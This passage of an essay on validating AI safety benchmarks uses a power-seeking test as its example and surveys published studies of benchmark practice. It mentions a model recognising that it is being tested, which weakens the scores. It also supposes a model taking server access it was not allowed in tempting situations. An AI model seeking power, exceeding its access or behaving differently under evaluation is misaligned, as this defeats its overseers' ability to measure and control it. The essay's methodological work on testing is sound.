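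His alternative is to start by checking the assumption most likely to be wrong. When one AI model has written every question, that is usually the assumption that its questions are typical. The developer can begin by reading 50 of them next to the model's answers, which takes an hour or two and may reveal obvious traps or repeated scenarios.

The next step should be to buy about 100 questions written by people who have seen only the definition. If the model gives power-seeking answers to 20 of them, the interval runs from 13% to 29%, so even this small set would reveal the problem in the developer's test. A second generator is also worth adding because it costs less than human writers, but it may have the same tendencies as the first.

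The developer can then have people label the flagged answers and a sample of the passed ones, and run the test on the same model after instructing it to seek power. Training altered models or replaying thousands of real conversations makes more sense once the simpler checks have not overturned the claim. A developer who only wants to watch for change can start with the null test instead.

### What benchmark developers do at present

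*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of current practice. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks that measure something similar.

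Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Applied to the developer's test, they would mean roughly the following.

1. **Define the phenomenon.** State whether requests for permission count as power-seeking, and score access, budgets and shutdown separately.
2. **Measure only the phenomenon.** Check how much the answer format affects the score, and whether automated scoring reads the answers correctly.
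3. **Use representative items.** Decide which situations the test should cover, sample from all of them, and vary the wording.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** If the questions adapt an older set, explain what changed and compare the results.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Keep some questions private in case the others end up in training data.
6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Justify the number of questions and report the uncertainty of each score.
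7. **Analyse the errors.** Find out whether the failures have a cause other than power-seeking.
8. **Justify the test's validity.** Explain why these tasks and scores fit the definition, and how the test compares with similar ones.

They advise publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. This would show which steps the developer left unresolved. But no item explicitly covers using a second generator or checking for test recognition, so a developer could answer every item in good faith and still report 4%. The item on representative sampling comes closest to catching the error.

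The survey also leaves out AI companies' internal pre-release tests, and only 8.1% of its benchmarks concern alignment. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks, 89% use fixed data, and 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges. For 79%, a pass or fail rate is the main or only result. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Without severity levels, opening an unneeded folder would count the same in a power-seeking score as disabling a shutdown command. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and say their counts indicate trends, but the overall pattern is too lopsided for small errors to matter.

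Yu and colleagues also have a checklist, in which they label each item as low, medium or high effort. These labels are useful to a developer with little time, because some of the most helpful items, such as stating which risks the test leaves out, require only a paragraph.

The best source on the reasons for these gaps is a small set of interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) with five people who had built safety benchmarks. All five knew of ways a benchmark can lose validity over time, but four had never updated theirs and had no plans to. They cited weak incentives and the time and money required. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Another worked on mental health, where new data is hard to get and even psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm.

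The exception was a developer who gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date because he assumes models will soon have trained on anything he publishes. He called validity "an extremely high bar" and was glad when others at least attempted reliability.

Those who worked in industry said that their own safety evaluations used internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests draw on user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They may well be closer to real use, but outsiders can rarely examine them to see which of the four steps they support. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the whole field. Their reasons are plausible, though, and suggest that more checklists won't help much unless somebody pays for the work or asks to see the results.

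### Whether models change too fast for validation

Many developers would object that all this takes too long. If a full validation takes three months and the developer replaces the model after two, the result arrives too late. The theory itself gives this objection some support. Evidence of validity doesn't "travel" with a test, as *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* puts it, so a tester has to collect it again for each new population and use, and each new AI model is arguably a new population. *The interpretation-use argument* defends Kane's approach but mentions the criticism that it is too flexible to be practical.

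However, the developer can reuse much of the work for another model, including the definition, the human-written questions, the second generator and the recipe for making altered models, if it keeps the questions private. For each model, it mainly needs to remeasure the judge's error rates and repeat the check for test recognition, because both depend on the model. Test recognition in particular can change quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute found across three Claude models.

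The harm from skipping the work depends on what the developer does with the number. Suppose a company sees a score of 4.3% and stops requiring a person to approve the model's changes to its servers. If the model's real rate in tempting situations is closer to 20%, it will take access it shouldn't have about 200 times in every 1,000 such situations, not the 43 the company expected. Without any number, the company would probably have kept the approvals. A stable but wrong score can therefore do more harm than no score, and each repeated test that gives the same result makes people more confident in it.

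Salaudeen and colleagues propose matching the standard of evidence to the possible harm. If a score only helps engineers choose between two training runs, a mistake wastes some effort and a quick test is enough. The same evidence can therefore be enough to go ahead in one setting but not in another. They say the developer should decide how much risk is acceptable before looking at the evidence, mark where the evidence is weak, and review the claim with outside auditors and other people the decision affects. The developer should then publish the decision and the reasons for it.

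Their framework also allows a decision while specific gaps remain, if safeguards limit the harm and a date is set for review. This is probably the best answer to the complaint about speed. The developer in the example could release the model for tasks that involve no access to servers, require human approval for everything else, and set a date for testing a second judge and more realistic scenarios. In the release note, the developer would report the 4%, 18% and 21% side by side and would not claim that the model rarely seeks power.
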